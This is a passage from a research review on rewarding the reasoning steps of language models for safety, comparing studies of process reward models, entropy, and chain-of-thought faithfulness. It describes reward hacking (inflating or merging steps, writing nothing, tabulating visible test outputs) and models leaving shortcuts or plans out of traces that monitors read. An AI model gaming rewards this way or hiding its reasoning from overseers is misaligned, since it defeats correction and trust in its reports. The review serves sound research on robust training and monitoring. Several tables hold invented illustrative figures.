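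A better way to locate the decision would be to intervene at only one step, such as the first, fifth or tenth. If the phrase worked just as well at the tenth step, the earlier steps could not have committed the model irreversibly. RECAP's results under attack suggest that early steps can be overridden. Even after the attacker writes a fixed sentence followed by about 100 tokens of harmful planning, the trained 8B model answers safely almost every time. How much the early steps determine a model's answer seems to depend on its training.

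Hu and colleagues also cite work in which steering a reasoning model through its internal activations worked best only after the model had finished formulating the problem. That study concerned reasoning in general and used a different kind of intervention, so it doesn't contradict SafeThink. But it is a reason not to assume that the first steps are always decisive.

### What "Beyond SFT" measured

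Jia and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made a model more certain at the points where it reconsiders its reasoning. This could mean that the model settles its safety decision sooner, but that interpretation depends on what they rewarded and measured.

The paper's objective gives each response a single reward, $R(x, t+y)$, where $x$ is the request, $t$ the whole trace and $y$ the answer. The rewards come from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper also describes these as "token-level" signals, but the objective has no separate rewards for steps and the training data had no step labels. The token-level penalties that keep the model close to its starting point may explain the term. This is a process reward but not a step-level one, so the results of the analysis can't be attributed to scoring individual steps.

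For the measurement, they used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 0.14. The team took passages from traces by the original model, a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, and had three models process exactly the same text. They then averaged the entropy at "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively":

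| Model | Unsafe requests (AttaQ) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Imitation of safe traces | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Jia and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.09 as a sign that the model explores fewer unsafe paths and settles more decisively. They see the small change on mathematics as evidence that the model can still explore where exploration is useful.

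The entropy figures don't support a conclusion about safety decisions, because entropy measures certainty about the next token, and a model can be just as certain when it is about to comply with an unsafe request as when it is about to refuse. On the benchmark of unsafe requests, the original model's entropy was already only 0.24, far below its 3.12 on mathematics, but its safety score was a poor 0.37.

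Imitation alone lowered the entropy by 0.12 bits, compared with 0.15 for reinforcement learning, so most of the fall also occurred without any reward. All three models processed the original model's text, so the trained ones were measured on passages they might never write themselves.

Finally, the analysis averages over every reflection word in the trace, regardless of position, so a model that became certain at the second sentence could have the same average as one that did so at the twentieth. Splitting the results by position would help a little, but the text would still come from the original model.

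Reflection words may not mark the point where the model decides. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found reflection mostly confirms the model's earlier answer and rarely changes it. If the same is true of safety decisions, a "wait" near the end of a trace could come long after the model has decided.

### Controls for a convincing test

A convincing experiment would measure forced answers in at least three models: the original, one trained with step-level rewards and one trained with an outcome reward. The third is needed because outcome rewards can also change the reasoning, as in the bank-details email example from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and so might move the decision point.

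The comparison should use two trained models that are equally safe in their final answers. A model that refuses more at the end will usually refuse more after every step, so a higher refusal rate after step 1 may reflect general caution rather than an earlier safety decision. Researchers can match the models by choosing from copies saved during training. SARA and RECAP already nearly match for the 14B model on ordinary harmful prompts.

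Adding caveats after the decision makes the decision come earlier as a fraction of the trace, just as padding raises SARA's early-recognition score. Comparing only traces of equal length isn't ideal either, because the long ones may come from harder requests. It is safer to use the same requests for every model and force answers after fixed amounts of text, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. This also avoids dividing the trace into steps.

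The test must include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Suppose a charity worker wants a leaflet that warns pensioners about scam messages. Here are invented refusal rates for two models that treat the con-man request identically:

| Request | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-man message, both models | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Leaflet, model X | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
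| Leaflet, model Y | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only model Y has learned to tell harmful and harmless requests apart early. The gap between its refusal rates on the two is already 0.75 after step 1, while model X's gap is only 0.15 after step 1 and grows to 0.90 by step 3. X refuses almost anything about scams at first and needs the rest of its reasoning to find out which requests are harmless. This difference doesn't show on the harmful request alone, where both models seem to decide at step 1. An ordinary test of safety and over-refusal would also miss it, because the models' final answers are equally good.

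Such an experiment is feasible. Testing three models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with five cutting points and ten answers at each, would take 60,000 short answers. That is far fewer than one round of STAIR's tree search requires, though the answers would also need to be graded.

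## Whether models learn safety or only rewarded wording

The argument that step rewards mainly teach wording has three parts. First, a judge or process reward model scores the text, not the computation that produced it. Second, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the score. Third, a sentence in the reasoning trace need not affect the answer, so the model can identify the danger and still write a scam message, or refuse for a reason it never states.

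The first part is true because every scorer described so far works from text, but the other two need evidence. The best evidence on how training affects step scores comes from mathematics, where a program can check whether higher scores lead to more correct answers.

### High rewards for wrong solutions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. They ran the training twice, with a different PRM each time. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, so the reward was its lowest step score.

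| PRM | Reward | Accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." |

The abstract summarizes the two runs together as having rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3–4% accuracy means about one problem solved. The sentence that received a high reward from Qwen's PRM contains no mistake because it makes no mathematical claim.

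To find out how much of the Skywork reward depended on style, Tiwari and colleagues gave the trained model problems from AIME 2025. They then had its solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, and scored both versions. The mean reward was 0.246 for the untrained model, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the trained one's rephrased solutions. The share due to style is the part of the gain that rephrasing removed:

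$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the model reasoned better. A wrong solution that looks more thorough would also keep its higher score when reworded. The 43% therefore measures only how much of the gain depended on exact wording, and the share that doesn't reflect better reasoning could be much larger.

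The comparison also lacks a control because it doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained model. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by 0.02 on average. If the untrained model's solutions lost the same amount here, the style share would be about 38%.

In that separate test, rephrasing, lengthening, shortening or reordering ordinary solutions changed the average score by no more than 0.04 with either 7-billion-parameter PRM, so by this measure the PRMs barely respond to style. Yet wording mattered a great deal once a model had trained against the smaller Skywork PRM. A safety judge can therefore pass a paraphrase test before training and still reward particular phrasing after a model has trained against it.

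Removing the question lowered the average score from Qwen's PRM by only 0.07. A safety judge with the same weakness would give a high score to the reasoning step "This request could cause harm" regardless of what the user had asked.

### How far the result applies to safety

This set-up was likely to fail because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so the PRM rarely had a correct solution to reward. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, differences in reward can only reflect how the wrong solutions look.

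A more capable model can learn from a PRM. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a PRM that writes out its reasons before judging each step. The reward was the PRM's final verdict on the solution. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward was based on the true answers.

Good attempts are easier to find in safety training. The 8-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues used for SARA already answered about 80% of ordinary harmful prompts safely before training, so most groups of attempts contain something worth rewarding. But the model can also produce the rewarded wording easily, by mentioning harm in a single sentence, and then give either a safe or an unsafe answer.

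Safety training therefore seems less likely to end like the AIME experiment, with high rewards and bad results. It is more likely to produce a model that answers safely but whose written reasoning has no effect on the answer. This would be harder to notice, because both the reasoning and the answer would look fine.

### Splitting steps, merging steps and writing nothing

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewards that used the individual step scores. One was

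$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution. Suppose a rejected solution has eight correct steps and two wrong ones. Its reward is 0.32. If the model splits the eight correct steps into eighteen smaller ones, the reward rises to 0.36 although the mistakes are still there.

The model learned to inflate its step count. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training later took 39, because it broke simple additions into several calculations. The team tried four ways of using the process reward model (PRM), and the one that produced this step inflation gave the lowest accuracy.

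Another formula divided each step's score by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. With this formula, the model put its whole solution inside a single step tag, which Rahman and colleagues call step reduction.

Without format rules, the PRM's overall verdict was no harder to exploit. The model attempted the given problem, then added a different one that it could solve. The PRM gave full marks based on the added problem, while accuracy on the given problems fell to nearly zero.

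Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found even simpler tricks. They used a reward close to the lowest step score. Padding can't raise this reward, but a trace with no steps has no bad step to lower it. After about 30 iterations of training against a PRM built from human labels, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model began producing blank lines or a few words, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

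With a PRM built without labels, the same model did not fail until about iteration 100, when it began writing one correct opening step and then stopping. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it named the two cases to consider and went no further, and the PRM gave this response a score of 0.99.

SARA's early-recognition score rewards both padding and merging, and the mathematics results make it more plausible that a model would learn these tricks during training. Comparing the number of sentences in SARA's traces, and their length in words, before and after training would show whether it did.

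A safety judge that checks only for harmful content could also reward an empty sentence such as "This is a sensitive subject and I should think about it carefully", which is harmless but doesn't commit the model to anything.

### Evidence from safety training

In an experiment with parts of SARA's reward, rewarding early recognition alone raised the share of safe answers from 87.9% to 93.3% under attack and from 79.8% to 87.4% on ordinary prompts. If the model had learned only to write sentences about harm, its answers should have stayed the same. The result counts against the strongest version of the argument, that step rewards change only the wording.

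However, the answer-only reward made answers even safer. The sentences that SARA's judge accepts also state a decision. A model that often writes "so I must refuse" may well refuse more often, even if it has learned little about what makes requests dangerous.

The rephrasing test would separate some of these possibilities for SARA. Researchers could reword the traces of both the trained and untrained models, have the same judge score them again, and calculate how much of the reward gain disappears. If a large share disappeared, the trained model would have learned phrases the judge scores highly. If none did, the trained model might still be writing meaningful warnings that don't influence its answers.

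### The case for rewarding the reasoning

Ignoring the trace also causes problems, especially when there are few possible answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that compare two replies, write a critique and name the better one. A judge that guesses is right half the time. Correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. This mismatch was rare in mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

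A safety decision is more like the judge's choice than a mathematics problem. A model that refuses the con man only because his request contains the words "bank codes" earns the full outcome reward, but it would also refuse a charity that used those words when asking for a leaflet about scams.

Wang and colleagues had human critiques of the same replies, so they could reward a judge for giving good reasons. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, their reward was

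$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique's main points are similar enough to those in the human critique, and 0 otherwise. A good critique gets no reward when the verdict is wrong. After about 70 training steps, both models trained this way consistently outperformed versions trained on verdicts alone.

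How similarity is measured also matters. Wang and colleagues avoided recall, the share of the human's points that the model mentions, because it tended to cause reward hacking. A long list of criticisms can score well on recall even if most are irrelevant. SAVeR²'s checklist has a similar weakness, since it does not penalise adding imaginary risks to the real ones.

Results from safety training give some support to the same view. Removing the reasoning score from SAVeR² made its answers to jailbreaks less safe, so rewarding the trace seems to have improved behaviour as well as wording, at least in that method. SARA also had a lower rate of mismatch between reasoning and answers (DSAR), so rewarding traces can make the two agree more often.

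### Agreement without dependence

A reasoning trace can agree with a model's answer without having influenced it. For example, the phrase "bank codes" might make a model write "this looks like fraud" and, independently, make it refuse. The trace and the answer would match every time, but removing the trace would not change the answer. DSAR can't detect this because it compares two labels without testing whether changing the reasoning changes the answer.

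In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish three properties that a trace needs to show how the model reached its answer. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer.

- The trace is sufficient if a reader could predict the answer from it, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
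- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

The "this looks like fraud" trace is sufficient, since a reader can guess from it that a refusal follows, and it may even be complete. But it isn't necessary, because the phrase in the prompt would have caused the refusal anyway. Researchers can estimate sufficiency and completeness by observing traces and answers, but they have to change the trace to test necessity.

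### Editing the safety sentence

Suppose a trace contains the sentence "This message would work on real pensioners" and ends in a refusal. A researcher edits that sentence, leaves the rest of the trace alone and samples new answers. Here are invented refusal rates for three models that behave identically before the edit:

| Edit | Model that uses the meaning | Model that reacts to the phrase | Model that ignores it |
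|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Delete the sentence | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase: "Someone could defraud an actual pensioner with this" | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Reverse: "This message would not work on real pensioners" | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Deleting the warning identifies the model whose answer doesn't depend on it. Paraphrasing the warning and reversing its meaning can distinguish the other two models, which deletion can't. The second model has learned that a certain phrase comes before a refusal, so it still refuses when adding "not" turns the warning into a reassurance.

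Deleting a warning from a model's reasoning trace may not change the answer, even if the model relies on the warning, because the next sentence may repeat it. Later sentences may also contain a plan that the deleted sentence led to. A researcher can keep those later sentences to measure the deleted sentence's direct effect on the answer, or have the model rewrite them to measure its total effect. Deleting a sentence also shortens the trace, so the researcher should compare the result with that of deleting a neutral sentence of similar length.

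In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose rules for such edits in mathematics, though they haven't yet reported confirmatory results. An edit must change exactly one claim and no more than about 20% of the step's tokens, without adding a new argument or revealing the expected answer. Before anyone sees the result, independent checkers must approve the edit and the researcher must record which way the answer should move. Counting words as tokens, adding "not" changes one word in eight, or 12.5%, so it would meet the token limit.

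Changing "so I will decline" to "so I will help" would not test whether the model's answer depends on the danger it identified, because the edit reveals the answer. This makes SARA harder to test, since its judge rewards sentences that combine a danger with a decision. A fair test would have to edit the danger and remove the decision. Otherwise, it would show only that the model follows its stated plan.

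Some evidence suggests that early wording affects safety. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's hidden state once, near the start of its reasoning, in a direction learned from pairs of safe and unsafe traces, then let the model continue without further edits. On 273 StrongReject requests, the share of outputs with both a safe trace and a safe answer rose from 29.06% to 82.05% for an 8-billion-parameter model. A four-condition experiment found that about 98% of the net benefit of an edit at one early position came through the next token, which the edit had changed.

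Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the written token, so text at the start of a trace can affect what the model does next. But this doesn't show whether sentences that a reward has taught a model to repeat have the same effect. A model might write "This request could cause harm" in every trace, whether it goes on to refuse or to write a scam text, and in that case the sentence can't do much to steer it toward either.

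### How often models disclose what influenced them

Most studies of faithful reasoning address an easier question than the editing tests do. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the trace acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or invited them to agree with the user (53.9%).

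The figures depend on how the traces are classified. In related work on the same 10,276 influenced cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

These rates measure how often traces disclose a hint that influenced the answer. Even a trace that mentions the hint may not have caused the answer. Young also describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and paraphrased traces from Claude models. The answers depended on the traces much more in some tasks than in others, so a result for mathematics or multiple-choice questions may not hold for refusals.

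Measures of disclosure and dependence can even rank models in opposite orders. Jia and colleagues compared two models, one of which acknowledged influential hints 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. When the models couldn't read their own traces, the model that acknowledged hints more often changed its answers less. Jia and colleagues conclude that this change is an unreliable measure of dependence. They prefer a gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the trace and in the prompt, and which ranked the two models as expected. But two models are little evidence for choosing between measures, and disclosure and dependence may really be different qualities.

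### Training the answer to depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues also tried to make traces more faithful without grading them. They still reward the model only for its answer, but they change which parts of an attempt can update the model. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the trace contributes directly to the update. Another method, the update mask, prevents the answer from reading the prompt directly during the update, so information from the prompt has to reach the answer through the trace.

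These methods were tested on tasks that invite cheating. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model had to repair faulty code and earned reward for passing tests it could see. With every training method, it learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, often by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed this trick and described a normal repair, but after training with CoT Gradient they revealed it much more often.

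One experiment tested whether the benefit carried over to a situation absent from training. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on ordinary mathematics and then given wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model did, but its reasoning mentioned the hint in around 90% of the cases where it followed one. Its accuracy without hints didn't fall.

Both experiments made bad behaviour more visible without reducing it. In safety training, such a method might produce a model that still writes the scam text but whose trace shows that it complied because of the story about the novel. That would help someone monitoring the model, but it wouldn't protect the pensioner. Jia and colleagues didn't test harmful requests. Their methods don't change the reward, so a developer could combine them with a safety reward.

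### The dispute over rewarding traces

Some researchers doubt that training should reward reasoning traces at all. A trace is most useful to a monitor when the model has no incentive to make it look good, and rewarding what the model writes there can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. One option is to hide the trace from every grader during reinforcement learning and use it only for monitoring. SARA and SAVeR² instead show the trace to graders, and DeepSeek-AI also included the reasoning in what it graded for R1's safety reward.

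Hiding the trace from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Young cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In the mathematics experiment by Jia and colleagues, ordinary outcome training also made the model less likely to disclose the hints it followed. Rewarding only answers gives a model no reason to either hide or mention a shortcut.

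*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) examines when training on traces is safe. For the con-man request, much seems to depend on whether the trace reward supports or conflicts with the answer reward. If the answer reward favours refusal and the trace reward favours explaining the fraud, an honest explanation helps the model earn both. But if a faulty guard rewards the scam text as good fiction while a judge penalises any plan to write it, the model earns the most reward by writing the text and leaving the plan out of its trace.

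Penalising harmful content in the reasoning trace encourages the model to remove evidence, such as an explicit plan to comply. A reward for recognising danger encourages it to add sentences, which may be empty but don't erase the plan. SARA multiplies the two scores for the trace, so it creates both incentives. The penalty seems riskier for anyone who wants to monitor the model later.

### Remedies

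Most of the remedies with measured effects come from mathematics:

| Failure | Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model adds a problem it can solve | Rahman and colleagues allow one answer and no text after it | Accuracy near zero without the rule, 47.4% with it |
| Model splits or merges steps | Rahman and colleagues penalise this and update only on steps whose label matches the overall verdict | 44.0% accuracy on three tests, against 41.1% using the verdict alone |
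| Model writes almost nothing | Gadetsky and colleagues train the PRM without labels | No hacking in two mathematics models, later and milder hacking in a general one |
| Model writes almost nothing | Gadetsky and colleagues add checks of the true answer for 10% of the data | No reliable delay, and earlier hacking in one case |
| Right verdict, poor reasons | Wang and colleagues give the grader a human critique to compare with | Best grader's accuracy on 49 examples rises from 73% to 92% |
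| Trace omits a shortcut | Jia and colleagues update the model only through the trace | Far more disclosure, about as much use of wrong hints |
| PRM rewards style | Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs and training them on fluent errors | Not tested |

Safety training can directly adopt format rules, which are easy to apply but only stop tricks that someone has anticipated. For SARA, a limit on sentence length would stop the model from merging its whole trace into one sentence.

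The gain from matching step labels to the verdict is the best sign in these results that crediting individual steps can help, but the gain is small. Two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either would raise the three-test average by 1.1 points.

The result with the label-free PRM is more surprising, because it isn't especially good at finding errors. To find the source of its robustness, Gadetsky and colleagues had it label the steps in the original dataset, then trained another PRM on those labels in the ordinary way. The new PRM didn't reward empty text either, although the model trained against it eventually learned to put a complete solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method. Safety researchers have reason, then, to try several sources of step labels and compare them by training a model against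 a PRM built from each, since accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show which PRM will stay robust during training.

Human reference critiques would address a weakness of safety judges more directly. GPT-5 mini judged critiques correctly only 49% of the time without a reference, but 86% of the time when it could compare them with a human's main points. For the con-man request, a person would note once that the message works outside the novel, and the judge would check whether the same point appears in the model's trace. Someone has to write a critique for each training prompt, but Wang and colleagues reduce this work by training a second reward model on a small set of human critiques and updating it as the judge's writing changes.

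Stopping training early is even simpler. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on the human-labelled PRM scored 74.7% on a standard test at its last checkpoint before the collapse, compared with 70.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The reward kept rising as the model collapsed, so only an outside measure could show when to stop. In mathematics, that measure is accuracy. A safety team would need human ratings or a judge not used in training, and would also have to check for over-refusal.
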